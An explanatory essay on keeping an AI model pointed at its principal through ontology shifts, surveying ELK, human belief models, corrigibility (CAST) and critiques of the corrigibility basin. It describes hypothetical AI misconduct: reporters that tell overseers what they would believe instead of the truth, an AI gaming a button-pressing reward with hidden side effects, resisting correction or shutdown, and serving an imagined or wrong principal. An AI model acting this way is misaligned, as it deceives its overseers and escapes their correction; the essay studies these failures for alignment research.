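Suppose the question is "Is this still Ada?" and the predictor is the assistant's world model. Reviewers who know Ada read her messages, listen to her calls and label 10,000 cases. The reporter can learn to match their labels either as a direct translator, which reports what the predictor has inferred about who is there, or as a human simulator, which works out what a reviewer would conclude from the same messages and calls.

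| Case | What the predictor has inferred | What reviewers conclude | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada asks for a dentist's appointment | Ada | Ada | Yes | Yes |
| Ben writes and signs his own name | Ben | Ben | No | No |
| A scammer clones Ada's voice and knows her password | A scammer | Ada | No | Yes |

The developers need the reporter most in the last case, the only one where the translator's and simulator's answers differ. If such cases got into the training data, training would favor the simulator. Suppose scammers fooled the reviewers in 20 of the 10,000 cases. The simulator would match all 10,000 labels and the translator only 9,980, even though the translator was right every time.

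Even if every label were correct, a reporter that answers truthfully and one that simulates the reviewers would fit the labels equally well. The developers could go further by hiring actors to impersonate Ada and labeling those cases correctly. That would expose a reporter that simulates the reviewers, but not one that simulates the developers, who know about the actors. That second reporter would fail the first time someone fooled the developers too.

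Favoring simpler reporters may not help either. A translator has to handle the predictor's entire representation of the world, which may be enormous, while a simulator only has to model how people judge evidence. The better the assistant's model becomes, the more complicated the translator may have to be.

ARC's *ELK prize results* also discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, for instance because they are more sensitive to the predictor's internal state. An ordinary simulator gives the same answer whenever the evidence looks the same to a person. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that varies its answers by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers.

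Suppose 1,000 conversations look alike to reviewers, who would estimate a 5% chance that an impostor wrote each one, and an impostor actually wrote 50 of them. The translator answers "no" for exactly those 50. The randomizing reporter also answers "no" about 50 times, but on average only 2.5 of those answers fall on conversations the impostor wrote. Its answers vary as much as the translator's but are no better than guesses.

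Later experiments give some grounds for hope. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) surveys studies in which researchers could sometimes predict from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, even when the model's own answer was false. Such a model has information that its answers leave out. But if researchers train the predictor, called a probe, only on statements that people can check, it may learn to detect what people believe rather than what is true. Even perfect labels wouldn't rule this out, by the lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

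Anthropic's tool for translating activations into text avoids part of this problem, because its training doesn't reward agreement with a reviewer. If the predictor represents the scammer, the activations should be harder to reconstruct from text that omits the scammer. Ada's developers could use the tool to raise suspicions, but it is still unreliable, so a report that all was well would prove little.

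### Would a solution prove too much?

*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to ARC's report, argues that an automatic method that always produced a trustworthy reporter would need information that nobody had given it.

The argument asks little of the method. Its reporters must never answer "yes" when the true answer is "no", though they may make the opposite mistake. Each must also answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set, meaning the cases that people can label perfectly. Developers could then add the new case to the easy set and repeat the process:

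Yₙ₊₁ = Yₙ ∪ Y′

Here Yₙ is the set of cases in which the reporters so far answer "yes", and Y′ is the set in which the newest reporter does. None of them gives a false "yes", so their combined set contains no false "yes". If the developers can always find a predictor whose internal state settles one more case, the process can stop only when it has covered everything. This doesn't prove that the process would get that far, since each step might be smaller than the last.

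For the question "Is this still Ada?", the easy set might be ordinary days. The next reporter recognizes her when she has a cold, and a later one recognizes her after twenty years abroad. Eventually the reporters have to decide whether she is still Ada after a devastating stroke, or whether a computer simulation of her brain is Ada. People disagree about such cases because they care about different kinds of continuity. The labels from ordinary days don't show which kind matters, so it is unclear how the reporters could get the answer right.

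The discussion of the argument gives an example where the trouble is easier to miss. A surgical robot turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. All its organs work, and a reporter might well answer "yes" to "Is the dog healthy?" But the dog can no longer digest any food on Earth, so it starves. If the people who labeled the training cases had never heard of left- and right-handed molecules, they couldn't have trained the reporter to catch this. Mirroring a diamond does no harm, because it preserves everything we value about diamonds, so geometry alone doesn't show which objects we can safely mirror.

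One commenter replies that a reporter doesn't need to answer every question. It could answer "ambiguous" in the hard cases, and a planner could stay well away from them. Another commenter thinks the argument shifts from questions with objective answers to cases in which the question has no settled meaning. In this commenter's view, including more of those cases makes it less plausible that a suitable predictor always exists, so it isn't surprising that assuming one does leads to strange conclusions.

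The argument's defenders answer that a reporter also needs to understand our values to know when to stop. We revise a concept when it no longer serves our purposes, so a reporter must know something about those purposes to recognize when this happens. A third commenter suggests that the reporter could stay within what follows logically from the easy cases, which takes no knowledge of values. That would be safe, but the reporter might not be able to answer much beyond the labeled cases.

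The replies succeed against the claim that no useful reporter is possible, which the argument's defenders admit they have not formally proved. An assistant that recognized Ada on clear days and answered "ambiguous" after a stroke would be useful. The mirrored dog is harder to answer, because that case looks clear to everyone who trained the reporter. Armstrong's concept extrapolation has a similar weakness, since an AI can only ask about conflicts it has noticed. The argument also leaves room for slower methods, in which researchers could study the new model piece by piece and work out for themselves what had become of Ada.

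### Tracking by the person's own lights

Demski considers the problem from the perspective of the person who wants help. Suppose people want to get rid of depression but can't grasp a model that treats it as only a set of linked symptoms. An AI that uses this model understands every symptom but has no variable for depression. It could convince people that they were cured, but that would be fraud. It could adopt their cruder model, but that would waste its better understanding. Wentworth would have it translate between the two models as faithfully as possible. Demski thinks this is nearly right, but objects that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI shouldn't act on the best one available.

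Demski instead proposes that the AI use models that the person believes track what they care about. A model can be arbitrarily strange, as long as the person believes that, for example, its estimate of someone's depression is reliably correlated with how depressed that individual really is. A correlation with the person's own estimate isn't enough, because the AI could produce it by fooling the person.

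We often trust someone else's estimate over our own. Demski imagines a psychiatrist who has studied philosophy, has a doctorate in psychology, and has won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that led to better drugs and therapies. Most people would let this psychiatrist overrule them about how depressed they were, even if they couldn't follow the theory.

Suppose Ada wants to know which of 100 late-night messages from her account she wrote herself, and her memory is right about 90 of them. One assistant always agrees with her, so it is also right about 90. Another uses typing rhythm and the phone's location. It disagrees with her about eight messages and is right about all eight, so it gets 98 right. Ada can't see these totals, but she can test both assistants on messages that she and her friends wrote for the purpose. She can also ask how each one works and whether it could gain anything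 by misleading her. She may find that, by her own standards, the assistant that disagrees with her is the better judge.

Sometimes the variable doesn't exist. Demski extends Wentworth's ghost example by imagining someone who tries to please their ancestors' ghosts, and whose reasons for being honest, working hard and not murdering relatives all refer to those ghosts. A good enough AI could predict exactly how this person would react to learning that there are no ghosts. But the person might not trust that reaction, and might want help thinking it over before deciding what to care about instead. An AI that treated the predicted reaction as the person's real values would skip that reflection.

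Commenters disagree about how serious the case is. One thinks most of the person's values would be unaffected, because a wish to protect your family doesn't depend on ghosts. Another notes that people who light incense for ghosts may also like the smell or want to fit in with their neighbors. Whether an AI should keep lighting it for them depends on details missing from their stated reason.

Demski wants a method that fails gracefully when no good translation exists, preferably as a natural result of how we define the AI's target. De Blanc's method can't do this, since it gives every new state some old meaning. The tracking criterion allows for this failure, because nothing qualifies if Ada doesn't believe that anything in the assistant's model tracks what she wants. The assistant should then tell her that instead of pursuing the nearest substitute, such as whatever she clicks on.

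The assistant can influence what Ada believes about it, which weakens the criterion. The criterion also needs the right person's beliefs. An impostor who has taken Ada's place will readily confirm that the assistant tracks Ada perfectly, so the developers would have to record her standards while they were sure who she was. Demski presents the idea as a step in the right direction but doesn't give a procedure for working out what someone believes about a system they don't understand.

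### A formal account of mistaken feedback

Lang and Forré make part of this problem precise by asking how developers could learn what a person values from feedback when that person sometimes misunderstands what the AI has done. In an early experiment by other researchers, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes gave it good marks when it was only in front of the ball, so training rewarded the hand for appearing to grasp it. If the developers had known that these people believed the hand was holding the ball, they could have interpreted the good marks as approval of grasping.

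A human belief model, in Lang and Forré's sense, starts with a set of features that the person cares about. It also specifies how strongly each feature is really present in any course of events, how strongly the person believes it is present after seeing the evidence, and which sets of values the person might have. Two formulas connect these parts:

true value = Σᵢ λᵢ × Rᵢ

feedback = Σᵢ εᵢ × Rᵢ

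Here λᵢ is the real strength of feature i, εᵢ is the strength the person believes it has, and Rᵢ is how much the person likes the feature. Because Rᵢ is the same in both formulas, developers can work out Rᵢ from the feedback and then use it to calculate the true value.

Suppose Ada cares about two features. She likes it when the assistant completes a request (R = 1) and hates it when the assistant obeys an impostor (R = −5). The developers don't know these numbers, but they do know what she believed in each case:

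| Case | True features (completed, impostor) | What Ada believes | Her feedback | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada makes a request | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| An impostor makes one, and Ada doesn't notice | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | −4 |
| An impostor makes one, and Ada notices | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | −4 | −4 |

In the top row, a completed request is worth 1. In the bottom row, a completed request and an impostor together are worth −4, so the impostor alone is worth −5. The developers can now correct the middle row from the 1 Ada gave it to its true value of −4. Ordinary training would have treated the 1 as correct.

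Without the bottom row, Ada's feedback would show nothing about impostors, so values of −5 and +5 would both fit it. Lang and Forré call this leftover freedom the ambiguity, and call a model complete if the ambiguity is zero. In their example, a programmer reviews code and overlooks a security hole. Unless the programmer notices a hole in some other code, developers could infer that holes are good.

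They prove that a model is complete if the real features of every possible course of events are a weighted sum of features the person believed in at some point:

λ(ξ) = Σₒ Z(ξ, o) × ε(o)

In this formula, ξ is a course of events, o is something the person has observed, and the numbers Z can take any value, including negative ones. Ada therefore doesn't have to be right every time. Her correct belief in the bottom row supplies what her mistake in the middle row left out.

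The developers do have to know which cases she got wrong. If they thought she had noticed the impostor in the middle row, and had no bottom row to correct them, they would conclude that impostors were worth 0, and the assistant would learn that she didn't mind them.

### Maps between belief models

Nobody has a list of the features Ada uses, so Lang and Forré look for a different model that covers hers. A model covers hers if it can reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that hers allows. If a covering model is also complete, developers can use it to infer her values without learning her categories.

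They show that a model covers hers exactly when there is a morphism from her model to it. This is a linear map that carries each of her possible sets of values into the other model without changing either the true values or the feedback. A sufficient condition is a linear ontology translation in the opposite direction, Ψ, from the AI's features to hers:

Ψ(λ̂) = λ and Ψ(ε̂) = ε

The hats mark the AI's versions. De Blanc's map compared two models' predictions, whereas Ψ has to carry over both what happened and what Ada believed.

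Suppose the assistant distinguishes impostors who call from impostors who write, while Ada has one category for both. Ψ adds the assistant's two features. The morphism goes the other way and gives each kind of impostor Ada's value of −5.

The finer model can make Ada's values harder to learn. If she has only ever caught impostors who write, her own model still determines how bad callers are, because it treats callers and writers alike, while the assistant's model separates them and leaves the value of callers open. Lang and Forré prove that covering a model never reduces the ambiguity and may increase it. Developers could remove the extra ambiguity here if they knew that Ada didn't care which channel an impostor used.

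In a small robot example, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and should press a button, while a person watching from below can't see everything. The person doesn't care if the whole scene is rotated or mirrored. A model that distinguishes all 16 arrangements of hand and button can recover the right values from the person's feedback if developers require it to treat rotated and mirrored scenes alike. Without this requirement, the feedback isn't enough to determine those values.

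Lang and Forré suggest using the activations of a large AI model as the features of a covering model. They find it encouraging that sparse autoencoders extract features with a linear map. Developers would run the AI on what Ada saw, in a way that reproduces her misunderstandings, and learn weights that predict her feedback from the activations. They would then apply the same weights to the activations the AI produces when it sees everything. In ELK's terms, they would deliberately build a human simulator, learn Ada's values from it, and then switch to the AI's own understanding.

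Reproducing Ada's misunderstandings is the most speculative step. If she only lacks information, the developers can hide the same information from the AI. If she would misread the evidence even with all of it, they could prompt the AI to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version. But the studies of false answers suggest that a model can write what a person would believe while its activations still reflect the truth. An earlier version would have blind spots, but not necessarily Ada's. For example, it might not get the same jokes, and it might notice a forged signature that would fool her.

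The theorems also rest on strong assumptions. Ada's values have to be a weighted sum of her features, so if an impostor matters only when money changes hands, that combination has to be a separate feature. She has to give exact numbers, but in practice people usually choose between two options. Such choices leave an unknown constant in the feedback, and with ordinary activations the guarantee then fails. The translation also has to be exact, which Lang and Forré expect only from a very capable AI. They describe the practical proposal as preliminary and leave testing it to others.

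Their framework assumes that the feedback comes from the right person. If Ben filled in the forms while Ada was in the hospital, the developers would get an accurate account of Ben's wishes instead of Ada's.

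## Does this make pointing at a human as hard as encoding human values?

Intent alignment was attractive because the developers of Ada's assistant could leave the rest to her once they had found her in its new model and confirmed that it was her. They wouldn't have to write down what people value. They lose that advantage if finding her takes as much work as encoding human values, or if her requests need the same translation that her values would have needed.

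### One concept instead of many

Demski's compressed pointer lets an AI cooperate with someone it hardly knows, as a new employee can try to help the boss on the first day. The assistant's goal is to serve Ada's goals, whatever they are, so its goal can be much simpler than hers.

Pointing at a human requires fewer concepts to survive a change of ontology than encoding human values does. Suppose, for illustration, that each concept has an independent 95% chance of surviving. An objective that depends on 50 concepts, such as fairness, privacy and friendship, would survive intact about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). One that depends only on "Ada" would survive 95% of the time. Real failures wouldn't be independent, since a model without people in it would break fairness and friendship along with Ada. But the two objectives would be equally likely to survive only if all the concepts survived or failed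 together.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a similar case in a debate that the podcaster Liron Shapira hosted in 2025. Humans value many things, including blue skies, lazy afternoons and jokes. Harms argued that an AI that received most but not all human values might fill the future with the things it had learned to value and leave out the rest.

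Demski would also teach the pointer first because a system that understands that its job is to learn human values can help correct its own mistakes about them. One critic doubts that the pointer is easier to teach, because "do right by humans, whoever they turn out to be" is an unusual thing to value, and an AI might more readily learn an ordinary value, such as wanting people to have resources and the freedom to use them. This objection is fair, since an objective with fewer concepts isn't necessarily easier to train.

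### The principal in Corrigibility as Singular Target

Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, proposes a strategy called Corrigibility as Singular Target, which relies on this kind of pointer. A corrigible AI keeps its human principal in charge. It follows instructions, accepts shutdown and modification, and points out its own flaws. Harms wants this to be the AI's only basic goal, because an AI that also wanted to make paperclips would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to stop it.

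The strategy needs an identified principal from the start. In the debate, Harms gave the example of a stranger who asks Anthropic's model Claude to help set up a vaccine research laboratory. The stranger could be telling the truth or planning to make a weapon. A corrigible Claude would treat the stranger as a user, not as its principal, and check with Anthropic's staff. This works only if Claude can still tell who Anthropic's staff are, just as Ada's assistant has to tell Ada from whoever is typing.

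In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) list several places where a model could keep its understanding of its principal, including the conversation so far, a written prompt, an external database, the model's own weights, and a learned list of numbers added to its input. They propose comparing these for accuracy, stability, ease of updating and resistance to manipulation. The choice matters when the model changes, because weights and learned numbers, like probes, fit one particular network. Developers can give a prompt that names Ada to any successor that reads English, although the successor still has to work out who she is.

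Even with the principal settled, "keep this person in charge" needs a definition. Harms proposed a formula for how much power a person has and later added a warning that it had "failed catastrophically". In a simplified version, the formula uses two sets of preferences drawn at random, v and v′. The person really has v′. The formula takes how well v would be satisfied if the person acted on v, and subtracts how well v would be satisfied if the person acted on v′:

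power = E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))]

E is the average over all such pairs, and f is the outcome the AI brings about, given the preferences the person really has and the ones they act on.

Suppose Ada is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee. The drink she prefers is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. An assistant that always brings what she asks for scores 0 when v and v′ match and 1 when they differ, for an average of 0.5. A second assistant brings what she asks for only if she doesn't want it, and otherwise burns down the kitchen, which is worth −10 under either preference. It scores −10 − (−10) = 0 when v and v′ match and 1 − (−10) = 11 when they differ, for an average of 5.5. People usually ask for what they want, so the second assistant would usually burn down Ada's kitchen.

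Harms considers manipulation the hardest part of defining corrigibility, partly because the AI's actions affect whom it ends up empowering. After a year of the assistant's advice, Ada may want different things than she would have wanted without it. A pointer to "Ada" doesn't determine which version of her should be in charge.

### Finding Ada is not enough

One argument against pointing is that nobody has solved the problem even for diamond, which is much easier to define than a person. In the debate, Harms conceded that diamond maximization is a simpler goal than corrigibility and that we can't build a diamond maximizer. But Harms thinks corrigibility might still be easier to achieve, because a nearly corrigible AI could report its remaining faults, while an AI that nearly maximized diamond would have no reason to.

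Wentworth's pointers problem is a different difficulty that remains even if the developers have found the right person. What people want depends mostly on latent variables in their own world models, and they care about the true values of those variables, not just their own estimates. As in the depression example, the person's model may predict badly, and the AI's model may not contain what the person cares about.

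Asking people questions doesn't automatically solve this. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In some of the worlds, a genocide is happening in a distant country. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but otherwise doesn't notice the genocide. The AI learns that people prefer genocides to go unreported. It could ask the person to rank its actions instead, but a reliable ranking would require the person to understand what each action leads to.

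Ada's assistant could have this problem with one ordinary request: "Help my mother stay independent." To Ada, independence is a single thing. The people she has known who lived without help also made their own decisions and stayed in their own homes. Her assistant has a more detailed model and is comparing two plans:

| | Sensors and automatic prompts | A carer who takes instructions |
|---|---|---|
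| Help from other people each week | 0 hours | 15 hours |
| Daily decisions her mother makes herself | 2 out of 10 | 9 out of 10 |
| Chance of moving to a nursing home this year | 10% | 20% |

If this is a refinement, the assistant can show Ada the table. She might realize she cares most about the second row and choose the carer.

In a replacement, the assistant might predict how Ada's mother behaves from the timing of prompts, the position of the kettle and the tone of the last phone call. Its predictions could be very good without any variable for whose decision something was. The second row would then be missing. The assistant would truthfully tell Ada that the sensors mean fewer hours of help and a lower risk of a nursing home, and Ada might well agree to them. The assistant would have asked the right person and followed her answer, but Ada's mother would have lost most of her say over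 her own life.

So pointing at Ada still requires translation, but each request needs only some of the concepts translated. If this request depends on three concepts, those three and "Ada" must survive. With the earlier figures, that happens 81% of the time (0.95⁴), compared with 8% for all 50. A mistake about "independence" also affects her mother's care rather than everything else the assistant does.

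Wentworth expects that a general method for matching variables between models is possible, and that it could return an error when nothing matches. An error would at least alert Ada to the missing row. Demski adds that the principal has to trust the AI's beliefs. If an AI believes the moon is made of blue cheese and its principal doesn't trust that belief, the principal won't trust its plans for the moon, however well the AI understands the principal's wishes. So the assistant has to learn both what Ada wants and how far she trusts its model.

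### Understanding people and caring about them

A capable AI may understand what Ada means by "independent", but it also has to act on that understanding. Wentworth made this point in reply to a commenter who argued that an advanced AI will know what people's words refer to, including what a wiser version of the speaker would want them to refer to. Suppose training has taught an AI to maximize how often you press a button, and you promise to press it in return for a design for a fusion power plant. The AI may know exactly what you mean and still give you a design with side effects that you won't notice until you have pressed the button.

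Another commenter wasn't sure that the AI would even understand the request. The AI's concept of a fusion plant might include only what makes fusion efficient, while yours also includes the safety features. This is similar to the missing row in Ada's table.

How often this happens depends on how much an AI's concepts differ from human ones. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) traces much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to this question. Wentworth says Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects an AI's ontology to be fundamentally alien, at least where it matters.

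Yudkowsky replies that an AI may well have a recognizable concept of an electron, but he expects less overlap with human concepts about actions, and the least with reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own makeup. For example, "easy to understand" feels like a property of a textbook, but it depends on how much effort a human brain needs, and an AI may have nothing like effort. He considers both human values and corrigibility heavily reflective.

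If that is right, the pointer loses some of its advantage. Ada's body is an ordinary object that many models would include, but her role as principal depends partly on what the assistant takes itself to be. If the developers run three copies of the assistant and Ben sets up one of them, "the person in charge of me" could refer to one person or two.

Wentworth later replied that corrigibility may not be a reflective concept after all. An AI that has to predict people might also need many of our concepts, even if it never used them in its own planning. Another commenter compares this to predicting students' mistakes in a math problem, which is easier if you know the right answer. Likewise, it is easier to predict how people struggle to explain their values if you know what they are trying to say. But neither expects the AI to adopt those values just because it can represent them.

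The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote on this shortly before joining Anthropic, is more hopeful that the concepts will shape an AI's motives. Evolution couldn't have made humans directly motivated by reproductive fitness, because for most of history nobody had that concept. Language models learn what honesty and helpfulness mean early in training, so later training can build on those concepts. Carlsmith agrees that a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it, but thinks early understanding makes the motivation more likely.

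Carlsmith also argues that an AI's motives don't need to be very human-like if its job is to follow instructions safely. An AI that ruled the world would need almost exactly the right values, but one that follows instructions mainly has to reject options such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown in the situations it meets. Similarly, many image classifiers are reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no person would make. Carlsmith doesn't think this guarantees safety, because alien motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in new situations, and an AI with long-term goals of its own might look for a harmful plan that its scruples don't quite rule out.

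This tolerance applies more to how the assistant is motivated than to whom it serves. An assistant that mistook Ben for its principal could be honest with him, follow his instructions and let him shut it down. It would pass most tests of safe behavior and still give him Ada's bank statements.

### Which mistakes can Ada correct?

*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* presents Christiano's argument for corrigibility, which concerns one AI building another. An AI with a distorted copy of someone's values will tend to pass on the distortion. A corrigible AI wants its successor to share the person's actual preferences, so it has a reason to remove the distortion. Suppose the assistant wrongly believes that Ada loves phone calls. If it had copied that as its own value, it would build a successor that loved phone calls, but if it only wants what Ada wants, it will build one that can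 find out she hates them.

The same may be true of some systems that learn values. One commenter thinks an AI might also correct itself if it worked out values roughly as people do, kept looking for errors in its own reasoning, and started close enough to the truth.

For a pointer, though, the process corrects mistakes about what Ada wants but not about who she is. If the assistant mistakes Ben for its principal, it will try to build a successor that serves Ben more faithfully. The successor would inherit this mistake just as it would inherit a distorted value, and Ben may not want to correct it.

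In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI research fellow and Harms's opponent in the debate, doubts that developers can correct even the first kind of mistake reliably. He compares them to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake. The shipbuilders will soon fix the leaks, but to make the ship survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. AI developers don't have such a theory. They can train a model on examples of its bad behavior until the behavior stops, but they won't know whether they have removed the cause.

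Gillen lists ontology shifts among the flaws that testing might miss. Another is that the AI might seek the approval of an imagined overseer. If the imagined overseer stays crude while the AI becomes more intelligent, the AI can easily win arguments against it. If the imagined overseer is very detailed, the AI knows which bad actions the real one would overlook. Ada's assistant could serve an imagined Ada for years, and no test would reveal this as long as the real Ada would have given the same answers.

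A commenter on Gillen's article asked why the AI couldn't notice such a problem emerging and warn its developers. Gillen thinks this could happen in some cases, but expects many changes to be too sudden, just as people often realize all at once that they don't endorse one of their habits. The commenter replied that people often lose their religious faith in stages and suspect what is coming. The assistant would have time to ask Ada about the problem if its concept of her broke down over several weeks, but might not if it reorganized its model overnight.

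Gillen's criticism has changed some minds. Harms used to describe an almost corrigible AI as a ball that rolls toward full corrigibility, but now thinks this image hides how much depends on the engineers, because a small change in training can cause a large change in behavior. Herd, who argued in 2024 that instruction-following was the easier target, agreed in a comment that there "really isn't much of a basin".

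Gillen isn't convinced that corrigibility is simpler than human values, and points out that it would have to be simple for the training process, however simple it seems to people. Even so, Gillen would choose corrigibility, because values have to be right on the first try, while a corrigible AI leaves some room to improve. A critic and a defender of the strategy therefore agree that its main advantage is the chance to recover from mistakes, which for Ada depends on the assistant still listening to her.

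### Habits that carry over, and smaller tasks

A commenter on Armstrong's typology of ontological crises is more optimistic. An AI has to extend its values to unfamiliar cases long before its basic categories change. The commenter thinks that if this goes well until the crisis, it is "overwhelmingly likely to continue to go well". That would help whether the AI was given a pointer to a human or a full set of values.

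A good record is reassuring only if the earlier cases tested the ability that later cases will require. In another commenter's thought experiment, an AI that models the world as quantum fields learns to predict what a person will approve of. It does well while the person is there to be predicted. Once the person is gone, it has to rely on whatever combination of field variables used to match their behavior, which may not resemble the person at all. Ada's assistant could likewise have a perfect record until she takes a long flight with her phone off, and then start doing things she would never have approved.

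Smaller tasks reduce the risk more directly. Wentworth points out that agents don't have to evaluate everything they care about in order to make a decision. If Ada's utility is a sum of separate parts, it looks like this:

U = u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + … + uₙ(Xₙ)

To evaluate an action that changes only X₂, the assistant only has to compare u₂ before and after, because the other terms cancel. When Ada asks it to pay her electricity bill, it needs to know which bill, which account and when the payment is due. Its model can leave out her idea of independence without harm. Each time Ada asks for one particular thing, she limits which terms the assistant affects. An AI with a full set of values could also ignore the terms it didn't affect, but nobody would have set that limit.

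A reviewer of Harms's proposal suggests that AI development may be moving in this direction, because software is now written by teams of Claude models in which each model does a fairly simple task. The reviewer also expects people to be tempted to give AIs broader goals. Ada's requests range from paying a bill to looking after her mother, and the broader ones depend on more of her concepts.

| | Pointer to Ada | Full set of human values |
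|---|---|---|
| **Refinement requires** | Choosing which of the finer parts count as Ada, then clarifying the terms of each request as it comes up | Making similar choices for every valued concept, and for how to weigh them against one another |
| **Replacement requires** | Finding Ada in a model with no entry for her, then rebuilding the concepts each request uses | Rebuilding every valued concept, including "person" |
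| **If the AI misunderstands one concept** | Ada can correct it if she notices and the assistant still listens to her | The AI may resist correction, unless its values include accepting it |
| **If the AI has the wrong target altogether** | The wrong person may approve of the mistake, so someone outside has to step in | Someone outside has to step in, and the AI may resist |
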